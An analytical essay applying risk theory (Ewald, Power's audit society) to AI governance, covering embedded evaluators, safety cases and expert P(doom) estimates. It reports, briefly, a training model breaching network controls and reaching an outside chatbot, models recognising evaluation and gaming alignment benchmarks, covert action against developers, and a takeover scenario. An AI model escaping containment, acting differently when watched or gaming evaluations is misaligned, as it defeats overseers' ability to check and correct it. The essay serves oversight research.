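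Ewald's title refers to René Descartes, who searched for certainty by supposing that a powerful demon was deceiving him. A cautious decision-maker has to suspect that the demon has "slipped into the folds of an apparently innocent enterprise", as the essay is quoted in Arnoldussen's *Precautionary Logic and a Policy of Moderation*. Officials then consult science "less for the knowledge it offers than for the doubt it insinuates". For example, a toxicologist who can't rule out harm gives the regulator a reason to act, even if she hasn't shown that there is any.

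The Civil Code held people responsible for what they should have foreseen. Precaution also holds officials and companies responsible for dangers they could only have suspected, so a lack of proof is no longer much of an excuse. Scientists can't say how much suspicion is enough, so Ewald expects politicians to take over decisions they used to leave to experts.

Ewald thus moved some way towards Beck. He had once written that anything could become a risk, but in *The worry of uncertainty*, an interview with Politique Internationale, he makes an exception for "those events for which we do not have enough data". He still thinks that government continues where data are lacking, and he regards the three regimes as complementary. A state can, for example, both compensate injured workers and ban a suspect chemical.

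### Precaution against terrorism

The precautionary principle comes from environmental law. German lawyers developed a "foresight principle" in the 1970s, and governments adopted the best-known version in the Rio Declaration of 1992. The declaration says that where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

Aradau and van Munster argue that governments began to reason about terrorism in a similar way after 2001, with much less regard for cost. They find four ideas in the war on terror: no level of risk is acceptable, planners should assume the worst case, suspects must show that they are harmless, and an attack would do grave and irreversible damage. An insurer, by contrast, accepts that some losses will happen and spreads them.

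One of their examples is the British practice of holding terrorism suspects without trial at Belmarsh prison. They mention a press report in which the evidence was a pair of boots donated to Chechen rebels. The government could hold a prisoner without proving that he had planned an attack, and it was up to him to prove that he was harmless, which was as hard for him as it had been for Castel's asylum patients.

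Surveillance also spread. An insurer sorts people into groups with different rates, but officials who think anyone could be a terrorist have no reliable groups to sort by. The Home Office's report on the July 2005 London bombings called the four bombers "unexceptional". Aradau and van Munster link this problem to identity cards and biometric checks for the whole population, though they add that the police kept profiling minorities.

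They also cite Tony Blair's defence of the Iraq War in March 2004, when he asked whether people would prefer him to act on intelligence that turned out to be wrong, or to do nothing and hope. Critics gain little by telling a politician who argues this way that the evidence is weak, because he has already said so. But Blair had first presented the intelligence as knowledge and stressed its limits only later, so precaution may have been more his excuse for the war than his reason for it.

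The Iraq War is also a doubtful example of precaution. Anderson (2010), in *Preemption, precaution, preparedness*, uses "precaution" for a proportionate response that halts a process officials have already identified, such as the build-up of greenhouse gases. "Preemption" means acting before a definite threat has formed, as the American security strategy of 2002 proposed, and it often creates new threats. The distinction is useful because it shows that someone can support the Rio Declaration without supporting the invasion of Iraq.

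Anderson's third category, preparedness, means limiting the effects of an event that officials may be unable to stop. After Britain passed a law on emergencies in 2004, for example, cities planned evacuation points and emergency medical centres. In *Preparing for the Next Emergency*, Lakoff (2007) observes that preparedness becomes especially prominent where threats reach the limits of insurance.

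### Archives and enactments

Planners preparing for an event that has never happened need a way to estimate its effects. *Enacting catastrophe* (Collier, 2008) describes one method, "enactment", in which planners simulate an event and trace its effects on whatever is in its path. Collier contrasts this with archival knowledge, which relies on records of past events from which an actuary can calculate a rate. He follows enactment from American planning for nuclear attack in the late 1940s, through models of natural hazards, to assessments of terrorism risk that experts proposed using to distribute federal money.

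Suppose that a planner in 1950 imagines a bomb exploding over a city at noon. The inputs are the size of the bomb, the number of people at each distance and the share of them it would injure. Say that it injures half of the 20,000 people within one kilometre and a tenth of the 60,000 people between one and three kilometres away. The output is

20,000 × 0.5 + 60,000 × 0.1 = 16,000 injured.

If an attack would create a need for 16,000 hospital beds and the city has 4,000, it is 12,000 short. A planner can work out how many field hospitals the city would need without estimating how likely the attack is. An insurer could not set a premium from this result, because a premium depends on the probability of a loss as well as its size.

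Modellers can assign probabilities to scenarios. Anderson describes a Risk Management Solutions model that simulates about 2,000 possible pandemics, which differ in how infectious and lethal the virus is, where it breaks out and what countermeasures follow. The outputs include the number of deaths and a curve that shows how likely losses are to exceed a given amount. In a simplified example, the modellers give each pandemic a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, and 40 of the pandemics would kill more than a million people. The yearly chance of a pandemic that deadly is then about 40 in 100,000, or 1 in 2,500. If the modellers had chosen 1 in 50,000 for each pandemic, it would be about 1 in 1,250.

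The company also uses data on real epidemics, so it combines archives and enactments more than Collier's contrast suggests. But no archive has records of 2,000 pandemics, and some of the inputs have to come from judgement.

Other enactments use people, as in Dark Winter, a June 2001 exercise in which twelve former senior officials played the US National Security Council. The organisers told them that somebody had released smallpox in shopping malls in Oklahoma City, Philadelphia and Atlanta, and journalists questioned officials at a mock press conference. The inputs were the attack, assumptions about how smallpox spreads and the players' decisions. The outputs were findings about weaknesses in the country's defences and considerable alarm, which both came up in congressional hearings and helped prompt action on bioterrorism.

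Alarm doesn't make an attack more likely, and an exercise's results depend on what its organisers assume. One case leads to 1,000 new ones in the third round of infection if each patient infects ten others, but to 27 if each infects three. Collier is right that an enactment is more than someone's opinion, since a critic can change an input and run it again, but a coherent simulation can still start from the wrong number.

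### Enactments and archives of AI

AI developers and governments rely on enactments because they have hardly any record of the disasters they fear most. One kind of enactment is the red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. People with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those without it.

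Nobody built a weapon, and the trial did not produce a probability that anybody would. Anthropic could not determine whether the model had reached the level at which its policy required stricter safeguards. It released the model with those safeguards and called the decision precautionary and provisional. Anthropic acted because of this doubt, which closely fits Ewald's account.

In an incident drill, participants imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how to respond. In 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA ran two exercises in which officials and companies applied their existing procedures to imagined attacks on AI systems and got a better idea of what they would need to tell each other. CISA used the exercises to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on what companies should voluntarily report and how the government would respond.

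However, DIIS's *How do we prepare for the 'next terrorist attack'?* reports that Aradau and van Munster later found that counter-terrorism exercises often amount to managing entrances, exits and movement, and play down how catastrophes arise. Likewise, an AI drill that begins after thieves have copied a model can improve the response without showing anyone how to prevent the theft.

*AI 2027*, a takeover scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, starts from trends in computing power, assumptions about how far AI will speed up AI research, and war games. The result is a story with dated events and two endings. In one, the leading company keeps racing and loses control of its AI. In the other, it slows down and keeps control.

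*AI 2027* was meant to inform the decision whether to slow down AI development, but its influence on that decision is hard to trace. US Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it. Asked whether the government could pause if AI got out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Anderson notes that a British report with four scenarios about infrastructure and climate change warned readers not to treat any of them as a prediction. The same advice applies to *AI 2027*, especially to its dates, which are its least reliable part even though they are the easiest to remember.

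Incident databases are archives of reported incidents. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents for 2024 in the AI Incident Database, 56% more than the year before. An actuary could not calculate an incident rate from this figure, because nobody knows how many uses of AI the incidents came from. The increase may also simply reflect more reporting by journalists.

Even one recorded incident can inform a decision. OpenAI introduced its automatic stop for training jobs after one model reached an outside chatbot in September 2026. It needed to understand only that failure to make the change, whereas an insurer would have wanted hundreds of cases.

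### Can precaution be kept within limits?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precaution can justify almost any measure and its opposite. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets out the argument that if governments must regulate whenever an activity might harm health or the environment, they must also restrict regulation, because regulation might also do harm. The Cato Institute's *paralyzing principle* gives the example of arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, the existing limit might cause slightly more than 100 deaths a year. A stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year, or roughly $2 million per life, leaving households with that much less to spend on other things, including their health.

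People who agree to be cautious may still disagree about what caution requires. In an example the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake is dying and somebody proposes adding iron acetate. Losing the lake counts as −12, and the chemical's effect on animals that drink the water counts as −5.

| | The chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
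|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

One cautious rule is to choose the option with the better worst case, which means doing nothing, because its worst case is −12, compared with −17 for adding the chemical. Another is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between a result and the best one available in the same situation. The maximum regret is 5 for adding the chemical and 7 for doing nothing, which means adding the chemical under this rule.

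柏葉 reports a related complaint by the French economist Olivier Godard and colleagues that imagining the worst does not help when there are several worst cases. A government that fears both a runaway AI model and a rival state's lead could cite precaution to justify either slowing its developers down or speeding them up.

Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein attacks a version few of them hold. Most versions cover only serious threats, and the harms of acting and not acting are rarely equal. The philosopher David Resnik would require a scientifically plausible threat and a response that is effective, proportionate and reasonable in cost. Courts have enforced limits of this kind. In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, but said that a purely hypothetical risk would not have justified it. In December 2004 Britain's highest court ruled that the detentions at Belmarsh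 were disproportionate and discriminatory, since the government detained foreign suspects but not British ones.

Proportionality is harder to apply without statistics, because it depends on how likely and how bad the harm is. Spending €10 million to prevent a loss of €10 billion is worthwhile if the chance of the loss is above 1 in 1,000, and wasteful if it is 1 in 1,000,000. When nobody can tell which probability is closer to the truth, it matters more that officials can revise the measure.

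Revising a precaution depends on new evidence. Anthropic could run further trials and relax its safeguards if the model proved less capable than it had feared, whereas a prisoner at Belmarsh could do little to show what he would have done if free. A regulator that bans an AI model outright has a similar problem, so it will usually learn more from a limited release, with a date for reviewing the restrictions and a list of results that would justify lifting them.

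## Power's audit society and the auditing of AI

A regulator that allows the release of an AI model on conditions needs somebody to check that the developer is meeting them. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued that audits had spread through British public life without much evidence that they worked, and that they often reassured the people who ordered them more than they improved the work being audited. His argument can now be tested on AI companies, which have recently begun to let outside evaluators into their offices.

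### Assurance at a distance

Power traces the spread of audit to political demands for accountability. British governments in the 1980s and 1990s gave hospitals, schools and universities more control over their budgets and then wanted to know how these institutions were using it. Ministers could not visit them all, but auditors could do so and report back, and accountants already had a method.

The method relies on checking systems of control more than the work itself. Suppose a company pays a million invoices a year and requires a manager to sign each one. An auditor picks 60 at random and finds a signature on all of them. If managers had failed to sign 5% of invoices, the chance of this result would be

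0.95^60 ≈ 0.046,

or less than one in twenty. The auditor can be fairly confident that managers sign nearly everything, but she doesn't know whether they read what they sign or whether the company needed the goods. Power calls this the control of control.

An auditor also needs records to sample, and a history department or a hospital ward doesn't naturally produce suitable ones. So its staff have to write down their aims, choose measures of performance and document what they do. Power calls this making the organisation auditable, and it may affect staff more than the auditor's visit does.

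Power also noticed that people keep relying on audits even after audits fail. When a company collapses soon after a clean audit, people usually blame the auditor and call for stricter audits, and they rarely ask whether any audit could have found the problem.

### Decoupling and colonisation

Power describes two extreme ways audit can fail. In decoupling, an organisation appoints a few people to produce what the auditor wants, while everyone else works as before. In colonisation, people reshape the work itself to do well in the audit. For example, when officials grade university departments on their recent publications, a historian has reason to write four quick articles instead of one long book.

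Power's argument can be tested, even though these opposite outcomes may both seem to support it. Audits could prove him wrong by finding real faults that the organisation then corrects, with an improvement that shows up in a measure the auditor didn't use.

This openness to evidence separates Power from much of governmentality studies. He shares its interest in ordinary techniques, and borrowed Miller and Rose's distinction between a programme of government, which sets out what rulers hope to achieve, and the technologies meant to achieve it. But a hospital's records could refute a claim that audit left the treatment of its patients unchanged, whereas no such records could refute Ewald's statement that nothing is a risk in itself.

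Critics complained that Power had not explained why audit persists when so many people dislike it. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) answers with a model of the audit trail. People who document their work every day gradually come to think in terms of the documents, so they keep producing them even if they doubt the audit is useful. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher would have to observe habits forming over years.

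### Experts who protect themselves

In 2004 Power turned from audit to risk management, in a lecture to accountants and a short book. *The Risk Management of Everything* argues that experts had begun to manage two kinds of risk at once. The primary risk is the one they were hired to deal with, such as damp in a house. The secondary risk is that people will blame them if they get it wrong. A surveyor who suspects damp but writes only "we recommend a specialist inspection" has managed the secondary risk, but the buyer still doesn't know whether to buy the house.

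Fear of blame made Castel's psychiatrists confine patients. Power's experts respond to the same fear by leaving a record that they followed the correct procedure, and may avoid giving a judgement at all. The effort to avoid blame has no natural end, because almost anything can damage a reputation. In *Risky business*, Power writes that it sets organisations on "an endless quest for knowing the unknowable".

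The publisher's summary of Power's *Organized Uncertainty* (2008) goes further, and presents risk management as much less about real dangers than about accountability and legitimacy. That is too sweeping, since fire insurers, for instance, did want fewer fires. Power's account fits best where nobody can easily tell whether the danger has fallen, as with the worst risks of AI.

### New York's hiring audits

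New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use software to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), the auditor has to calculate an impact ratio, meaning a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. If the software selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is

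0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75.

American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the software, though it might face a discrimination claim under other laws.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. Only 18 employers (4.6%) had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice that applicants are supposed to see. Another team, led by Lara Groves, found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

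These counts do not show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide whether the law covers their software. Wright and colleagues called their paper "Null Compliance" because a missing audit may mean that the employer broke the law, that its software falls outside the law, or that it uses no software at all. Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or an employer with a bad result may have stopped using the tool or decided that the law did not apply to it.

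In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city enforced the law. The city department in charge had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and three quarters of the calls about hiring software never reached the right department.

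The bias audit itself examines what the software does, so it gets closer to the product than most of the audits Power studied. But it yields only a few ratios, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. City officials mostly checked whether the paperwork was there.

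Power's theory explains less of this than one might expect. Decoupling and colonisation happen to organisations that are audited, and most of these employers had apparently avoided an audit. A simpler explanation is that the law let employers exempt themselves and the city rarely checked. The comptroller's review counts slightly against Power, because it was also an audit of controls and it found a serious weakness in them.

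### Evaluators inside the companies

Frontier developers chose to give auditors access, at least formally. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that staff of the non-profit METR would have "employee-like access". Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues.

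Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It said it could require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing examiners inside large banks, but those examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its conduct, and METR has no such power.

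The new terms replaced much weaker ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on an internal report that Anthropic had written. Anthropic had the right to block publication, but it neither did so nor redacted anything.

The first major result under closer access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR writes that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader scope than the categories announced three weeks earlier. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published its main conclusions and a table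 of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement of documents that the public can't see, which is a nearly pure case of assurance at a distance.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They differ in what they inspect:

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Model, controls or paperwork |
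|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Model and controls |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success; a test of the monitoring system may follow | Model and controls |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, with access to some models and to safety case documents | Mostly controls, with some testing of models |
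| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Model |

Goodfire's work is hardly an audit, because its main readers are OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares it to contract work.

The other evaluators publish under several restrictions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects employees and guards against gossip, but it also leads the evaluators to rely on what has been recorded. If an engineer mentions a worry about a training run over lunch, only an evaluator in the building can hear it, and it may never reach the report.

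Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot for which OpenAI pays the computing costs but no fee. Transluce will study at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it can't publish results about such models. It will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings.

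Many researchers were disappointed, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported complaints that the programme fell far short of the promise. The dispute grew in December, when Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the restrictions could leave Apollo unable to say whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

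Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats an evaluator's right to explain the limits of its assessment as essential. Power might call this secondary risk management, since a list of limitations also protects the evaluator if something later goes wrong. The list helps readers only if it tells them which conclusions to doubt. "We saw one stage of training and can't speak for the others" does this, unlike a general warning that no assessment is perfect.

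These evaluations examine the work much more directly than the audits Power described. A team that searches training records for misbehaviour checks the model, not just the company's procedure for checking it. But models sometimes show signs of recognising that they are being evaluated, which weakens any audit that relies on tests.

### How a safety case is built

OpenAI wants its assessments to complement its safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says that a safety case has to be a defensible argument. The people writing a safety case start with one main claim, divide it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and support each with evidence. They also have to state their assumptions.

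Suppose the main claim is that a model in training will not damage computers outside the company. A simple case might consist of:

- a claim that the network blocks outside connections, supported by 300 failed attempts to break out;
- a claim that monitors would detect a breach within 15 minutes, supported by simulated breaches;
- a claim that staff would stop the job within one more minute, supported by drills;
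- an assumption that a model can't do serious damage in 16 minutes.

An auditor who only reads the document can check whether the argument is coherent and whether the test reports exist. To check the controls, she can trigger an alarm without warning and time the response. OpenAI's incident of 20 September would have refuted the third claim, because the job kept running for hours after the monitors detected the breach. To check the model, she can run her own tests in which it tries to break out, using methods the developer has not thought of.

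The evidence may still be weaker than it looks. If each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, all 300 would fail with a probability of

0.9999^300 ≈ 0.97.

The tests would almost certainly find nothing, but a model that made a million attempts during training would succeed about 100 times. Neither drills nor break-out tests can establish how much damage a model could do in 16 minutes. An auditor can point out that the whole case depends on an assumption about that damage, but she may have no better estimate.

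In other industries, safety cases have sometimes become rituals. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded that a proper safety case would have revealed the fault, but that the people preparing the actual case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had treated the case as paperwork, which is decoupling in Power's sense.

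OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. OpenAI believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, but acknowledges that it is hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. Companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. That would be an unusually direct form of colonisation, because training would have reshaped the model itself to suit the audit.

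Power would expect developers to respond by producing the claims that are easiest to audit. For example, it is easier to measure how fast staff can stop a job than how a model will behave in an unfamiliar situation. A safety case is useful only if its writers also include the claims that are hard to audit and admit that the evidence for them is poor.

### Audits that found something

Some audits of AI have found faults. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. The report relied partly on a staff survey with few respondents and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. METR still agreed that the risk was very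 low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

In a second case, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had accelerated its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic said it was plausible that the factor exceeded 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. No outsider could have learned this from the public version.

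These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI audits are pure ritual. But Power could reply that in both cases the auditors corrected a document about risk, and that neither shows a company changing what it did with a model.

A better example is from 2025, when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with another technique to take over the computer session. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Outside testing led to a change in the product here, but a software flaw is much easier to demonstrate and repair than a tendency to deceive.

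Overseers have also delayed releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's governance, quotes testimony by Zico Kolter, chair of the board's safety committee, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. The committee is internal, but it will receive Transluce's full findings, so an outside evaluator could influence such a decision.

Readers could tell ritual from effective checking only with a record of what the evaluators in each audit asked to see, what the company refused, what they found, what the company changed as a result, and which later incidents they had missed. The company could also plant faults in its logs without telling the evaluators where. If they found 12 of 20, readers would know that they miss about four faults in ten, and would learn more than they do now from a later report that found nothing. Years of favourable reports that changed no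 decisions, followed by incidents that nobody had flagged, would support Power's argument.

Someone outside the company would need to see the whole record. In November 2026 a British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report on its research. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the omitted material because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

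## Are probability estimates of AI catastrophe a technique of rule?

People who can't see inside an AI company can still ask experts how likely a catastrophe is. Researchers have collected thousands of answers since 2022, and people in the field often volunteer their own estimate, or P(doom). These estimates are percentages, like the accident rates that insurers price and regulators limit, but they come from judgement rather than records of past cases. So far, people have used them mostly to persuade.

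### Who estimated what

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 authors of AI papers in 2023. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, a page on a prediction market, reproduces the group's question. Respondents had to assume that human-level AI would exist at some point, and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for the worst kind was about 5%, according to AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*

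The Forecasting Research Institute asked narrower questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests, spent months trying to change each other's minds and mostly failed. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* explains that they also estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the tournament the best exercise of its kind but reject its results as a guide to policy.

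Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. Each expert estimated the severity of only the risks within their expertise.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel. For its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists answered questions in May and June 2026 under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

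In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed a researcher who had resigned in protest. In doing so, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Hubinger said that AI could kill all humans and put the risk at more than 10% within the next decade. He said current models posed little risk, but he was concerned about superintelligence, which might emerge once AI systems help to build ever more capable successors.

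| Estimate | Event | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | An "extremely bad" effect such as extinction, if human-level AI exists | No date | About 5% (median) |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% (medians) |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, for each kind of risk | To late 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks (means) |
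| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid (expert medians) |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |

Some of the spread in estimates comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The experts in the Delphi study gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, while the median expert on the 2026 panel gave AI a 1% chance by then, even with rapid progress. But the panel defined catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, while in the Delphi study it could be a financial loss with no deaths. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, so five years of losses on that scale would exceed $100 billion.

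MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against combining the 24 figures, because the categories overlap. Treating 18 risks of 10% as independent would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years, which no expert had estimated.

Hubinger's figure differs for another reason: he and the panel disagree about the danger itself. He gives a higher probability than the panel's median expert does to a worse event in a shorter time.

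The form of a question can affect the answer even more than its content. In a public survey linked to the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered with a percentage and 1 in 15 million when they answered with odds. In the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a team member wrote that they were surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller among people used to working with probabilities.

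Reports can also distort experts' answers. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected a report that had presented its panel's forecast as a 23% probability of rapid AI progress. The average expert had in fact guessed that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that progress most resembled the rapid scenario.

### Could an insurer use these figures?

For Ewald, an insurable risk must be calculable, collective and convertible into money. In practice, an insurer needs a defined event, a reference class (a set of similar past cases), many independent cases and a loss that money can cover.

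The tournament and the 2026 panel used defined events. Officials could count the deaths, although they might disagree about whether AI caused them. The AI Impacts question has no date, and respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as extremely bad.

The estimates of extinction have no reference class. *AI as Normal Technology* reports that forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

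The losses are also not independent, as when one explosion injures every worker in an insurance pool. With extinction, the number of deaths is either zero or 8 billion. Money couldn't cover the loss either, since nobody would be left to pay or to claim.

A smaller disaster fits the requirements better. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Survivors could claim compensation, and such events might happen often enough to leave a record.

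### Thirty million or 240 million deaths

Governments can still use a probability that no insurer could price. The usual method is to multiply it by the size of the loss. With the superforecasters' median from the tournament, rounded to 0.4%, the expected number of deaths is

0.004 × 8 billion = 32 million.

With the AI experts' median it is

0.03 × 8 billion = 240 million.

Before considering any policy, an official who relies on the experts starts with an estimate more than seven times as large as the one the superforecasters would give. The experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them put the chance at 12% or more, which means at least 960 million expected deaths. Another quarter put it at 0.25% or less, which means at most 20 million.

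*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project with 22 participants who held opposing views. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

For some decisions these differences don't matter. A safety programme that cut the risk by a tenth would save 3.2 million expected lives on the superforecasters' figure and 24 million on the experts'. If a government would spend $2 million per life, roughly the cost per life saved of the stricter American limit on arsenic, the programme is worth up to $6.4 trillion or $48 trillion. A $100 billion programme is worthwhile on either figure. But if cutting the risk by a tenth required a long halt to AI development that cost the world $20 trillion, only the experts' figure would justify the halt.

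The assumption that the programme cuts the risk by a tenth is also a guess, and a government needs that number as much as it needs P(doom). Saeri and colleagues sought a similar number by asking their experts to imagine "pragmatic mitigations". The experts' estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities then fell from 21.5% to about 12%. But the researchers deliberately left the measures vague, so each expert may have had a different policy in mind. The result shows that experts think some measures would help, but a minister can't use it to decide which ones to adopt.

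### The case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count past cases, as a car insurer does. The second is to rely on a tested theory. Astronomers, for example, can use the thousands of small asteroid impacts they have observed to work out how often large ones should occur, and can use physics to estimate roughly how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. For extinction by AI there are no past cases and no tested theory, so forecasters are left with the third way, their own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

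They object partly on political grounds, arguing that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans the open release of AI models therefore owes an explanation to the people harmed by the ban, and citing an expert estimate of a 3% chance of catastrophe does not provide one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The tournament offers some support for this. Many members of the effective altruism movement worry about AI, and about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

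They place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, so they deliberately leave aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. But they also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. That probability judgement has no reference class either, so by their own standard it should carry little weight.

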